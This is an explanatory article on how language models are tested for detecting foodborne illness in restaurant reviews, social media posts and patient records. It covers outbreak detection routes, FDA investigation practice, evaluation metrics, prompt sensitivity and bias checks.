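# Language models in public health surveillance and outbreak decision support

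## How is a foodborne outbreak detected, and where does written text come in?

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to guide action. One of its uses is finding outbreaks. A foodborne outbreak is two or more illnesses that an investigation has tied to a common source. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads, use the term "vehicle" for the food or drink that carried the germ. Most of this work relies on laboratory results. But people also write about being ill, in restaurant reviews, on social media and in complaints to health departments. Doctors and nurses write notes about their patients, and journalists write about towns where many people fell ill at once.

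Health agencies are now trying language models on that text. A language model is a computer model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions to classify, extract and summarise information and answer questions. The agencies hope to detect outbreaks that laboratories miss, or to detect outbreaks sooner. How much the models could help depends on where the existing system misses cases and where it has delays.

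### From a meal to a cluster

Suppose someone eats a contaminated salad on day 1. The *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives typical dates for what follows. The diner feels sick on day 3, though the wait depends on the germ: six hours to six days for *Salmonella*, up to two weeks for *Listeria*. On day 5 the diner sees a doctor, who takes a stool sample, and the clinical laboratory has a result by day 9. It then ships the bacteria to a public health laboratory, which can take a week. Scientists there read the bacteria's complete DNA (whole genome sequencing), which takes another two to ten days. Around day 22 state officials add the result to PulseNet, a national network of laboratories that links illnesses by comparing bacterial DNA. On day 23 CDC scientists check whether this patient's bacteria closely resemble those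 from other recent patients.

Eighteen of those 22 days come after the visit to the doctor. A review the diner posted on the evening of day 3 would be online almost three weeks before the match, though the diner might blame the wrong restaurant, since the meal that caused the illness is often not the last one before symptoms began. The delay also means that the number of known illnesses can keep rising for weeks after the contaminated food has left the shops, which tends to confuse the public.

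If the bacteria match, the patients form a cluster. CDC's *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* distinguishes a cluster from an outbreak. A cluster is a group of people who got sick around the same time from bacteria with the same DNA fingerprint. It becomes an outbreak when investigators find something the patients have in common that suggests a single source. Investigators mostly look for this link by interviewing patients about what they ate. A patient first interviewed after the match has to remember meals from more than three weeks earlier.

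The Council to Improve Foodborne Outbreak Response (CIFOR), which writes guidelines for US investigators, reports that many clinical laboratories have stopped growing bacteria from stool samples and use molecular tests instead, some of which detect up to 22 pathogens in an hour. Doctors get an answer sooner, but the test leaves no live bacteria to sequence unless someone grows a culture afterwards. CIFOR therefore warns that a smaller share of cases may be sequenced, and that sequencing may happen later.

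DNA fingerprinting is barely possible for some germs. Laboratories cannot culture *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes weeks of diarrhoea. Gunn (2026) reports in *Why the US cyclospora outbreak is difficult to trace* that investigators of the large US outbreaks of summer 2026 had no genetic fingerprints and relied almost exclusively on interviews. By late July, federal agencies were tracking at least two outbreaks with close to 7,000 patients in total, according to Beach (2026) in *CDC, FDA say Cyclospora outbreak more widespread that originally thought*.

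### The cases that never reach a laboratory

All of this concerns patients who went to the doctor, but most people with a foodborne illness do not go. *Foodborne Disease Estimates for the United Kingdom in 2018*, by Holland and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) for the UK's Food Standards Agency, estimates that 2.4 million foodborne illnesses a year (95% credible interval 1.8 to 3.1 million) lead to 222,000 visits to a general practitioner and 16,400 hospital admissions. That is roughly one visit for every eleven illnesses. Similarly, *Review GIDE*, a UK Health Security Agency study of restaurant reviews by Laurence, Harris and colleagues (2025), reports that only about 10% of people with gastrointestinal illness seek medical attention.

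More cases go uncounted after the patient sees a doctor. The doctor may not ask for a sample, the laboratory may not look for the right germ, and the test may miss it. The share of cases missed varies between pathogens. Holland and Mahmoudzadeh list ratios of about 5 illnesses in the community for every laboratory report of *Salmonella*, 9 for *Campylobacter* and 2,500 for *Clostridium perfringens*, a common cause of short bouts of food poisoning. Laboratories test for *C. perfringens* only during outbreak investigations. In 2018 they reported 108 cases in the UK, against an estimated 85,000 foodborne cases. Norovirus patients stay away from the doctor partly because the health service advises them to, so that they don't spread the virus. *Listeria* and *E. coli* O157, by contrast, make people so ill that Holland and Mahmoudzadeh assumed every case reaches a doctor.

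The gap that reviews and complaints might fill is therefore widest for milder illnesses and narrowest for some of the most dangerous. This limits the value of finding the missing cases, though an illness that is mild in one diner can be serious in another.

The ratios also give a rough idea of how many cases a confirmed count misses. The UK had 207 confirmed cases in a *Salmonella* outbreak between August 2025 and August 2026 (Whitworth, 2026, *UK reports Salmonella outbreak with 200 sick and one dead*). If the general ratio for *Salmonella* applied, the true number would be around 970. But the ratio's 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 18.2, so anything from about 250 to 3,800 cases would be compatible with it.

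The national total is also uncertain. Of the 2.4 million cases, 1.4 million have no identified germ, and attributing these to food required assuming that food causes the same share of illnesses with an unknown cause as of those with a known one. Many of the underlying rates come from a study that stopped collecting data in 2009. A successor has finished recruiting, and Rowland's protocol, *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community*, gave September 2026 as the study's expected end, but no results seem to have come out by early December. Changes since the pandemic, such as more people using helplines and pharmacies, have probably further reduced the share of cases that are reported.

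### Routes of detection

CIFOR names two methods that detect most outbreaks. One is the laboratory route just described, which relies on clinicians and microbiologists being legally required to report infections on a list of notifiable diseases. The other is the complaint system. CDC's *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks* gives the example of a caller who tells the health department that several people became sick after the same group dinner. Sometimes the caller is an emergency doctor who has noticed an unusual number of patients with similar illnesses.

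Complaints can sometimes reveal an outbreak that PulseNet would miss, because they do not require a stool sample or a database match. In June 2022, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened an investigation based on complaints about one brand of French lentil and leek crumbles. The complaints described 35 people with gastrointestinal illness and 20 hospitalisations. *The Signal to Start*, an account by FDA staff (Grant, Blessington and colleagues, 2025), describes the case. The complaints pointed to two ingredients, sacha inchi powder and tara protein flour, but did not establish a specific source of contamination. They also helped prompt a recall.

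Syndromic surveillance uses symptoms instead of diagnoses. Analysts look for unusual rises in, for example, emergency visits for vomiting or calls to a medical helpline. In event-based surveillance, they look for outbreaks in news, official notices and other unstructured reports instead of in case counts. This matters most where laboratory reporting is limited or slow.

Written text plays a different part in each of these. Event-based surveillance consists almost entirely of text. Syndromic systems use the line or two that a triage nurse types. Complaints arrive as free text, and a restaurant review is in effect a complaint that wasn't sent to the health department. In the laboratory route, text comes in late, as interview notes and shopping receipts, after investigators have identified a cluster and want to know what the patients ate.

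### How the FDA decides what to pursue

Each route first produces a signal, which is a report or pattern that may indicate an outbreak but that nobody has checked yet. At the FDA, which regulates most American food apart from meat and poultry, the Signals and Surveillance Team checks these signals. The team is part of the Coordinated Outbreak Response and Evaluation (CORE) office.

According to Grant and colleagues, an official investigation usually starts when CDC has identified a cluster and given it a code. A team then works out whether an FDA-regulated food could be responsible. Its members look at who fell ill, where and when. They use a public database of genomes to compare the patients' bacteria with those that inspectors have collected from foods and factories, and they search the FDA's records of past recalls, consumer complaints and product samples. Once they have used this evidence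 to identify a suspect food, they decide whether to hand the incident to one of four Response Teams. They do not hand it over if the outbreak has ended or if the Department of Agriculture regulates the food. Sometimes they cannot identify the food responsible, and an outbreak of *Listeria* may need several evaluations over several years.

Since 2020, only 38% of the outbreaks known to come from an FDA-regulated product have had enough information for a transfer. In 2025, CORE evaluated 69 incidents, started 26 responses and issued 11 public advisories (Beach, 2026, *FDA report shows investigative teams reviewed 69 incidents in 2025*). A year-end tally listed thirteen outbreaks as unsolved (Beach, 2025, *FDA investigated more than 30 outbreaks in 2025*).

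These numbers suggest that teams need food histories as well as signals, because they often know that people are ill from the same bacteria but not what those people ate. A language model that only produced more signals would add to the incidents waiting to be investigated. One that extracted usable food histories might help more, but this is an inference from where incidents stall, and no one has measured it.

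### Three kinds of evidence

To link a food to an outbreak, investigators collect epidemiological, traceback and laboratory evidence.

Epidemiological evidence concerns what the patients have in common. In a *Listeria* outbreak that investigators eventually traced to enoki mushrooms from South Korea, 12 of 22 patients (55%) reported eating mushrooms, including enoki. A figure like this suggests that a food is the source only when far fewer healthy people eat it over a similar period.

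Traceback means following a food's supply records back to where it could have been contaminated. Suppose the patients ate at five restaurants in three states. Investigators collect the invoices and delivery notes and find that the restaurants bought lettuce from different distributors, but every distributor bought it from the same farm in the same week. The farm is then a much more likely source of the contamination than any of the restaurants.

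Laboratory evidence is a match between bacteria from patients and bacteria from a food or the place where it was made. Grant and colleagues report that in May 2022, FDA staff found that *Salmonella* from a cluster of patients was genetically related to *Salmonella* in samples collected from peanut butter and its surroundings between 2014 and 2017. Samples that old could not show what the patients had eaten, so the team combined the match with inspection findings and patient interviews before settling on a brand.

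A restaurant review, even a truthful one, provides only a little epidemiological evidence. How much of each kind of evidence an agency needs before it acts depends on the law as well as the science.

### The narrowing of FoodNet

The United States has cut back FoodNet, a programme in which CDC, two other federal agencies and ten state health departments track foodborne infections among about 16% of the US population. Its surveillance is active, meaning that staff regularly contact and audit more than 700 clinical laboratories instead of waiting for reports. FoodNet previously covered eight pathogens. Since 1 July 2025, the sites have had to report only *Salmonella* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*. Reporting is optional for the other six (*Campylobacter*, *Cyclospora*, *Listeria*, *Shigella*, *Vibrio* and *Yersinia*).

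The government told reporters that other systems already track the remaining six and that staff could now focus on core activities. CDC talking points obtained by NBC News suggested reduced funding was the reason. Minnesota and Maryland said they would keep tracking all eight, while Colorado said it might have to cut back, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*.

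The *Cyclospora* outbreaks turned the cut into a political dispute. In *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program*, Carter (2026) described Senator Jon Ossoff's attack on the cut. On 14 July 2026 Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote to CDC and the FDA asking them to restore FoodNet and other programmes. In *Sen. Klobuchar wants food safety programs the Administration cut put back*, the food-poisoning lawyer Marler (2026) argued that the case numbers in her letter were far too low because the counting system had lost its funding.

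That claim goes too far where FoodNet is concerned. CDC's *About FoodNet* states that the programme's active surveillance was never designed to detect outbreaks and that PulseNet has not changed. *Cyclospora* also remains on the national list of notifiable diseases, and Michigan, which had more than half of the known patients when Marler wrote, was never a FoodNet site. FoodNet's narrower reporting requirements are more likely to make trends harder to measure. *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) reports that federal researchers used mainly FoodNet data to show that the country is missing its targets for *Campylobacter* and *Listeria*, as well as for the two pathogens still on the mandatory list. Optional reporting will make the next such comparison harder to trust. CDC still listed the narrower requirements in July 2026, and it is unclear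 whether they have changed since.

### How to score a language model

Prompting and fine-tuning are two common ways to get a language model to do a task such as sorting reviews. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, without retraining it. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples of that one task. Laurence and colleagues tried both on Yelp restaurant reviews, prompting several large models, including Mistral-Large, and fine-tuning a much smaller one, RoBERTa.

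Annotators read each review and decided whether it described gastrointestinal illness, following rules that epidemiologists had written. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, compare the annotators' decisions with the output of the prompted Mistral-Large.

| | Illness, per annotators | No illness, per annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the review | 878 | 114 | 992 |
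| Model did not flag it | 47 | 1,417 | 1,464 |
| Total | 925 | 1,531 | 2,456 |

The usual measures all come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 878 of 925, or 94.9%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 1,417 of 1,531, or 92.6%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 878 of 992, or 88.5%.
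- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity), which comes to 91.6%. It is low if either of the two is low.
- The base rate is the share of true cases among all the items examined: 925 of 2,456, or 37.7%.

Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall". From here on, "recall" has only its food-safety meaning, the removal of a product from the market.

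In this table, a true case is a review that describes the right symptoms. No laboratory confirmed any of the illnesses, and a reviewer may have caught a virus at home, so a model could score 100% on every line without ever finding an outbreak.

The base rate is so high here because the researchers first kept only reviews containing words that might relate to illness, less than 1% of the total. If instead one review in a hundred described illness, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then among 10,000 reviews the model would flag 95 of the 100 true cases and 737 of the 9,900 others. Precision would fall from 88.5% to about 11%. In practice it would probably fall less, because reviews without any illness words are easy to dismiss and specificity would rise. Even so, precision on one collection of text is a poor guide to precision on another unless we know how common true cases are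 in each.

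## How accurately do language models recognise illness in reviews, posts and medical notes?

Software could identify restaurant reviews about food poisoning fairly accurately before language models could be prompted to do it. A 2018 classifier based on individual words had an F1 score of 87.0%, and its successors reached 89.6% in 2019 and 91.6% in 2020. In Review GIDE, a UK Health Security Agency study published in March 2025, the best prompted model also scored 91.6% on reports of illness. The test reviews differed, so the match is partly luck, but prompting doesn't seem to have made recognition much more accurate. It has made systems easier to set up, because the model needs few labelled examples. The same model can also list the symptoms and foods that a reviewer mentions.

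### Classifiers trained on labelled reviews

Effland, Lawson and colleagues described the 2018 classifier in *Discovering Foodborne Illness in Online Restaurant Reviews*. Epidemiologists labelled more than 10,000 Yelp reviews as "Sick" or "Not Sick", and the researchers trained several statistical models on them. The best was logistic regression, which gives each word a positive or negative weight and converts the total into a probability. It handles context badly. Scientific American reported that it flagged a diner who complained about a chunky texture and hoped not to get sick that night. It also missed a review whose writer misspelt "diarrhea".

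Most of a "Sick" review is about something other than sickness. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Opinion Mining and Public Health*, found that only a quarter of the sentences in such reviews dealt with illness. Their neural network therefore scores each sentence separately. If sentence *i* gets an illness score *pᵢ* and a weight *αᵢ* between 0 and 1, the score for the whole review is

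*p* = Σ *αᵢpᵢ* / Σ *αᵢ*

When every sentence in a review had equal weight, those about the service and the décor together outweighed the one about vomiting, and the F1 score was 59.8%. The score rose to 89.6% when the network learned a separate weight for each sentence.

Researchers can also use the weights to highlight the sentences that counted most. In one published example, a sentence about chills, cramps and vomiting had a weight of 0.82, while a later sentence in which the reviewer blamed the carrot juice had 0.00. An epidemiologist who read only the highlighted lines would have missed the suspected vehicle. Researchers still use this network, and *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (2025) applies it to New York reviews from 2023.

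The 91.6% came from BERT, an early language model that interprets each word in light of the words around it. BERT can't follow written instructions, so researchers have to fine-tune it. *Detecting Foodborne Illness Complaints in Multiple Languages Using English Annotations Only* (Liu, Karamanolakis and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the 2018 method on the same 2,975 reviews, of which 949 described illness. The published rates imply that the older method found 913 of the 949 and wrongly flagged 319 other reviews. BERT found slightly fewer, 905, but its precision was higher because it wrongly flagged only 122.

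The 2018 method had an F1 score of 83.7% on this test, compared with 87.0% in the original paper. A gap of two or three points between papers may therefore be due more to differences in the test reviews than to differences in the systems.

Liu and colleagues also wanted to cover other languages without labelling more reviews. A multilingual version of BERT that they trained only on labelled English reviews scored 82.0% in Spanish and 59.0% in German. Adding machine translations of those reviews to the training data raised the scores to 89.8% and 88.0%. But the Spanish and German test reviews were also machine translations, and real reviews, with their own slang, could be harder to classify.

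Much of the wider research is less dependable. *Foodborne Event Detection Based on Social Media Mining*, a systematic review from January 2025, covers a decade of studies, mostly of English text from the United States. The reviewers judged that 15 studies had a high risk of bias in how they chose their material, and that the risk was unclear in another 15. They also judged that 21 studies had a high risk of bias in how they defined the outcome they were trying to predict.

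### How the UK team labelled its reviews

For Review GIDE, Laurence and colleagues searched about a million Yelp restaurant reviews for words such as "vomiting", "poisoning", "the runs" and "chundered". They left out "ill", because many people type "I'll" without the apostrophe, and words for faeces, because many reviews complain about dirty toilets. The search found about 11,500 reviews. Annotators labelled 3,069 reviews from a random sample of these and marked 1,148 (37.4%) as reports of illness. If the sample is typical, roughly 0.4% of the original million reviews reported illness, not counting any that used none of the search words.

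The annotators followed a protocol by the agency's epidemiologists. They first looked for diarrhoea, vomiting, nausea, abdominal pain or bloody stools that the reviewer attributed to the restaurant's food. If a review named no symptom, they looked for a general statement such as "I got food poisoning". Reviews that mentioned the right symptoms did not count if the reviewer plausibly blamed them on an allergy, too much alcohol, irritable bowel syndrome or food that was too spicy. A general complaint of sickness did not count if the only symptoms were a cough and a runny nose.

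The protocol relies heavily on the reviewer's own account. In one of its worked examples, a diner became violently ill within 20 minutes of finishing a slice of pizza. The correct label is "illness", even though no common germ acts that fast. The epidemiologists considered excluding reviews with impossible timing but decided against it because so few reviews say when the symptoms began. A high score in this study therefore shows only that a model's labels agree with the protocol, even if some diners blamed the wrong meal.

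The first task was to decide whether a review reported illness. For the other two tasks, the team recorded every symptom and food mentioned in 500 of the reviews that did. Annotators sorted the symptoms into a few labels, using "general sickness" for reviews that named no symptom. They sorted the foods using a European database of about 10,000 items, which the team had mapped to 27 broad labels such as "poultry", "shellfish" and "eggs".

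### One review, three tasks

Take an invented review:

> Lovely room, slow service. I had the chicken Caesar salad and my sister had the mussels. I felt queasy in the taxi home, and by 3am we were both puking. Avoid.

The review passes the keyword filter because "puking" is on the list. If the writer had mentioned only feeling "queasy", which is not on the list, the filter would have discarded the review and no language model would have processed it.

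| Task | Relevant words | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Two diners vomited and the writer blames the restaurant | Yes |
| Symptoms | "queasy", "puking" | Nausea, vomiting |
| Foods | "chicken Caesar salad", "mussels" | Poultry, salad, shellfish |

For symptoms and foods, the language model only copies out the relevant words. Ordinary software then labels them, for example marking anything containing "puk" as vomiting and anything containing "queas" as nausea. If the writer had added that both sisters were allergic to something in the kitchen, the correct answer to the first task would be "no", even though the symptoms would be the same.

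The three outputs omit several details that an investigator would want, including that two people fell ill, that they ate different dishes and that the vomiting started in the small hours. They also don't mention egg, although Caesar dressing often contains it raw and eggs can carry *Salmonella*.

### Recognising a report of illness

Laurence and colleagues prompted seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Agencies that cannot send health data to an outside company can therefore use them. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. RoBERTa has 335 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest prompted model, Mistral-Large, has 123 billion.

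Mistral-Large did best on illness. Its F1 score for illness alone was 91.6%, which is the figure comparable with the earlier classifiers' scores. The study's headline figure for the model is a "micro F1" of 93.4%, which pools the results for "illness" and "no illness". With only two possible answers, this equals the share of all reviews that the model classified correctly.

| System | Labelled reviews used for training | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 score |
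|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 21,551 | 74.1% | 96.2% | 83.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues | 21,551 | 88.1% | 95.4% | 91.6% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned by Laurence and colleagues | about 2,150 | 83.7% | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| Mistral-Large, prompted by Laurence and colleagues | none | 88.5% | 94.9% | 91.6% |

The top two systems were tested on the same reviews. RoBERTa's test set was a subset of Mistral-Large's. The American and British results are only roughly comparable.

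"None" needs a qualification, because the team used about 600 labelled reviews to choose the best prompt. That is still far fewer than 21,551.

In Laurence and colleagues' study, some prompted models detected illness better than RoBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned model, but the results don't support their broader conclusion that prompted models do better in general. On the 615 reviews that both kinds of model processed, Mistral-Large classified 92.7% correctly and RoBERTa 90.2%, a difference of about 15 reviews, some of which could be due to chance. Of the other six prompted models, two did slightly better than RoBERTa, one tied with it and three did worse. RoBERTa also had only a tenth as many training examples as BERT had in the American study, and the British team accepts that more labels might have narrowed the gap. An agency that already has 20,000 labelled reviews could probably fine-tune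 a small, cheap model and lose little accuracy, while one with no labelled reviews would do better to write a prompt.

Both approaches do much better than a keyword search. Every review in the test contained an illness word, so a search for those words would have flagged them all, with a precision of 37.7%. Mistral-Large reached 88.5%, though its precision would be lower in routine use, where true reports are rarer.

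In contrast to the restaurant review results, *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) reports that the models' main contribution was higher sensitivity, and recommends using them to filter posts before people check them. With restaurant reviews, the old word-weighing method already had a sensitivity of 96%, so there was little left to gain. Opioid slang is probably harder to catch with a fixed vocabulary than vomiting is. The opioid researchers also suspect that some of the models' apparent errors were the human labellers' mistakes, which could be true of restaurant reviews too.

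### Symptoms in reviews and patient records

Prompting had a much clearer advantage on symptoms. Meta's Llama-3.3-70b had a micro F1 score of 91.5%, against 79.6% for RoBERTa, which had only about 350 reviews to learn from. The prompted model scored around 90% or more on diarrhoea, vomiting and abdominal pain, but only 76.9% on nausea. It found 25 of the 28 mentions of nausea in the test reviews, but also reported nausea in 12 reviews where the annotators had not.

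Nausea was also the hardest symptom in a study of Chinese patient records, *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The records came from a platform that connects hospitals and clinics across Wuhan. The study used the "chief complaint", the doctor's note of why the patient came, such as two days of fever with diarrhoea three times a day. From about 168 million outpatient records, the researchers selected those containing possible intestinal symptoms, limited these to four relevant kinds of department and drew 1,000 at random. Two trained annotators marked six symptoms and agreed closely (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

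The team tested 12 open models, all small enough to run on a single computer inside the platform's closed network. They reported a macro F1 score, which averages the scores for the six symptoms so that a rare symptom counts as much as a common one. The best model was Qwen3-8b, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a macro F1 of 0.89, a precision of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 0.91. Most models scored above 0.8 on diarrhoea, but nearly all scored below 0.5 on nausea.

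Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results on nausea and rash to the symptoms' rarity, which means models were trained on less text about them. That fits the British data, where nausea was the least common label. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, since nausea is not an obscure word and people also use it loosely to mean disgust.

A model's general reputation did not reliably predict its performance. Llama3.1-8b had a macro F1 of 0.35 to 0.40 on the Chinese complaints, but scored 0.69 on symptoms in English reviews in the British study. The symptom lists differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an agency would be unwise to choose a model based on tests in another language.

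Speed is also a constraint. Qwen3-8b took 3.64 seconds per record. The Wuhan platform collects roughly 150,000 outpatient records a day, so one such computer processing records one at a time would need more than six days to get through each day's records. Keyword filtering and batch processing would shorten this considerably. Qwen3-1.7b, a smaller model, took less than half as long and scored 0.85.

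Chief complaints are easy medical text because they are short and fairly standard. The results may not carry over to longer notes, where a doctor might write that the patient "denies vomiting" or "had diarrhoea last year". Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the models with a simple list of symptom words, which might do nearly as well on text this brief.

### Foods and missing ingredients

Cohere's Command-R-32b was the best model at listing foods, with a micro F1 score of 90.6%. It did well on common foods such as poultry, for which it scored 94.3%. Its accuracy on rarer foods is hard to judge because there were so few mentions of them. It found only three of the six mentions of lettuce, which can carry dangerous strains of *E. coli*.

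Fine-tuning worked badly here. Early versions of RoBERTa rarely predicted any food, because most labels appeared in only a few training reviews. RoBERTa reached 73.6% after the researchers added artificial reviews written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and cut the number of labels to 15.

The 90.6% score is for listing foods that the reviewer named. The annotators recorded "chicken" in a chicken Caesar salad but did not try to identify what was in the dressing, so neither they nor the models dealt with hidden ingredients. Laurence and colleagues call their handling of foods the weakest part of the work. They decided that inferring ingredients from dishes would be a large separate project. It would need probabilities, such as how often a restaurant's Caesar dressing contains raw egg, because recipes vary.

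This is a serious gap, because the vehicle in an outbreak is often an ingredient. Few customers would have thought to mention the sacha inchi powder or tara protein flour that came under suspicion in the 2022 lentil and leek crumbles. A list of named foods could still suggest a broad category to investigate, which is the use the British team has in mind.

### Invented posts and real ones

Restaurant reviewers tend to explain what happened, often at length. Social media posts are shorter and vaguer, and a study of conjunctivitis (pink eye) suggests that this greatly affects how accurately models classify them. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* (Deiner, Deiner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on posts about possible outbreaks. The models had to estimate the probability that a post described a real outbreak, the number of people affected, the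 severity and the type.

The researchers first wrote a program that assembled 1,152 artificial posts from stock phrases about places, symptoms and severity. Because they had chosen the phrases, they knew the right answers. GPT-4's estimates of outbreak probability had a correlation of 0.73 with the assigned values, where 1 would be perfect. But some of the posts were easier to judge than real ones. One contained the words "clearly an outbreak" and listed bleeding, blisters and loss of vision.

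The researchers then collected 370 posts from Twitter/X, 290 from online forums and 956 from YouTube. These posts had no correct labels, so for most comparisons the team judged the other models against GPT-4's output. On forum posts, the probability estimates of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a correlation of 0.93 with GPT-4's. Deiner and colleagues take such agreement as evidence that the models are reliable, but the evidence is weak because models trained on much the same text can easily make the same mistakes.

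A smaller test with human judges is more informative. Two ophthalmologists and GPT-4 each chose the cause of the illness in 90 posts from options such as bacterial, viral and not infectious. GPT-4's results below are measured against the doctors' answers and averaged across causes.

| Source of posts | Number of posts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 38 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
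| Forums | 26 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Twitter/X | 26 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

These numbers are imprecise because each source had only 26 to 38 posts, but the fall from 0.63 to 0.10 is too large to ignore. The fall probably has more to do with the posts than with the model. A parent who writes that pink eye has gone through the whole family usually doesn't say whether it was viral, and may not know. The doctors also often disagreed with each other. On severity, their agreement was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.69.

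The study does not directly address foodborne illness, but it suggests that scores on artificial posts poorly predict performance on real ones, and that questions about cause are much harder than questions about whether someone is ill. Review GIDE tested models on real reviews and did not ask them to name a germ.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Laurence and colleagues tried several reasonable prompts on each model, with no worked examples, one example or five. On the illness task, the gap in F1 between the best and worst combinations of prompt and number of examples ranged from 7 points for Command-R-32b to 22 for Llama-3-70b, with Mistral-Large at 11. The gaps were larger on the other tasks, at 44 points for Command-R-32b on symptoms and 49 for Llama-3-70b on foods.

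When each of the seven models was given its best prompt, the strongest scored 12 points higher than the weakest at recognising illness. A badly worded prompt could lower a team's results as much as a poor choice of model.

The effect of changing a prompt is hard to predict. Adding examples helped the best models recognise illness and symptoms, but it made every model worse at recognising foods. Deiner and colleagues found that moving the post from the end of the prompt to the beginning cut GPT-4's correlation with the right answers from 0.76 to 0.63. Their three rounds of rewriting the prompt had raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

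An agency will use one model, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the choice of prompt had large effects on single models. Qwen3-8b scored 0.89 with the plainest prompt and 0.78 with a more structured one, while Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.63 and 0.85. Some of this may be due to formatting, because the researchers' software recorded "no symptoms" whenever it could not read a model's output. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences between prompts as small and suggest that clear, simple instructions may be enough, but the differences partly cancel out when averaged over all their models.

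Anyone who uses these models still needs expert-labelled text, even though the models need no training. A few hundred labelled reviews are enough to compare prompts. Repeating the comparison whenever the model changes would be sensible, since the best prompt for one model can work poorly with its replacement.

### Three tests for bias

A model could also be accurate on average but less accurate for some groups of people. Laurence and colleagues ran three experiments on the illness task with Llama-3.3-70b.

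The model correctly classified 91.2% of reviews with conventional spelling and wording and 91.3% of the others.

In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the gendered words in 824 reviews that referred only to men or only to women, so that "he" became "she" and so on. Accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.9% for both sets of reviews, before and after the swap.

The third experiment changed marital status, for example by replacing "wife" with "girlfriend". Accuracy ranged from 94.2% to 94.7%. None of the three experiments found a statistically significant difference.

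This is reassuring about gender and marital status, but the comparison is between overall accuracy rates, so the model could have changed its answers on some reviews as long as the changes balanced out. The spelling experiment is less convincing because Llama-3.3-70b itself sorted the reviews and put more than half of them in the unconventional group. Poor results on heavy slang or on English written by learners could go unnoticed in such a broad group. The experiments also did not cover ethnicity or reviews in other languages.

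Laurence and colleagues expected the larger bias to come from the reviews. British survey data show that people with higher incomes eat out more and spend more when they do. A system that reads restaurant reviews will therefore tend to pick up illness among better-off people, even if the model treats all the text equally.

### Newer models and specialised ones

The review, patient-record and conjunctivitis tests all used models that are old as of December 2026. The British team used models from 2024, and even the Wuhan study, published in August 2026, used small models that had been available for over a year. There seems to be no published test of current models on restaurant reviews.

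Specialised models are an alternative to newer general ones. In *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six sizes of Qwen 2.5 for "infoveillance", the monitoring of online text for public health. They trained the models on 96 tasks and tested them on 39 others. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 57.9% on the English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. Its lead was smaller on tasks in Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian (61.4% to 59.1%).

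These scores are lower than the 90% or so for restaurant reviews, but the tasks are quite different. They include recognising hate speech, misinformation and particular objections to Covid vaccines, and many of the categories are rare. The specialised model scored 91.2% on distinguishing personal stories from news, and 41.7% on identifying the opinion that vaccines are unnecessary. None of the tests involved reports of food poisoning. The results suggest that training on related public health tasks can help a model with a new one, although the version with 7 billion parameters did slightly worse in English than the general model of the same size.

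Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes over nausea and depend less on the exact wording of a prompt. It is unclear how much that would raise the scores, because the best systems already agree with the annotators on more than nine reviews in ten, and some of the remaining disagreements may be the annotators' errors. They also won't supply an ingredient or a date that the reviewer left out. Access to the text is another obstacle. The British study used an archive of old reviews, and Food Safety News' *UKHSA investigates use of AI in outbreak detection* describes access to real-time data as an unsolved problem. Steven Riley, the agency's chief data officer, told the site that the methods needed further work before the agency could use them routinely.

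## Do flagged reviews and complaints lead investigators to real outbreaks?

Flagged restaurant reviews have led investigators to real outbreaks, but not to many. New York City's health department says Yelp reviews led it to ten outbreaks between 2012 and January 2018. Direct complaints to health departments lead investigators to far more. All of these results come from human staff and older text-mining software. There seem to be no published figures on how many outbreaks investigators have found by following up flags from a prompted language model.

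Once a report of illness has been recognised, investigators still need to know whether the restaurant or product the writer blames was the cause, and the writer often doesn't know.

### Why diners blame the wrong meal

People with food poisoning tend to blame the last restaurant they visited. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) estimated that this would be wrong 38% of the time. The team, led by Google researchers, used the location histories of people who had eaten at one of 132 suspect restaurants in Las Vegas and Chicago and later searched for terms that suggest food poisoning. The most recent restaurant was the most likely source in 62% of cases, the one before it in 19%, and an earlier one in another 19%.

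Nobody confirmed where these people fell ill. The researchers inferred it from how many other visitors to each restaurant had made similar searches. They considered only restaurants visited in the three days before a search, which leaves out home cooking and germs that often take longer to cause symptoms, such as *Listeria*. The true rate of misplaced blame could be higher.

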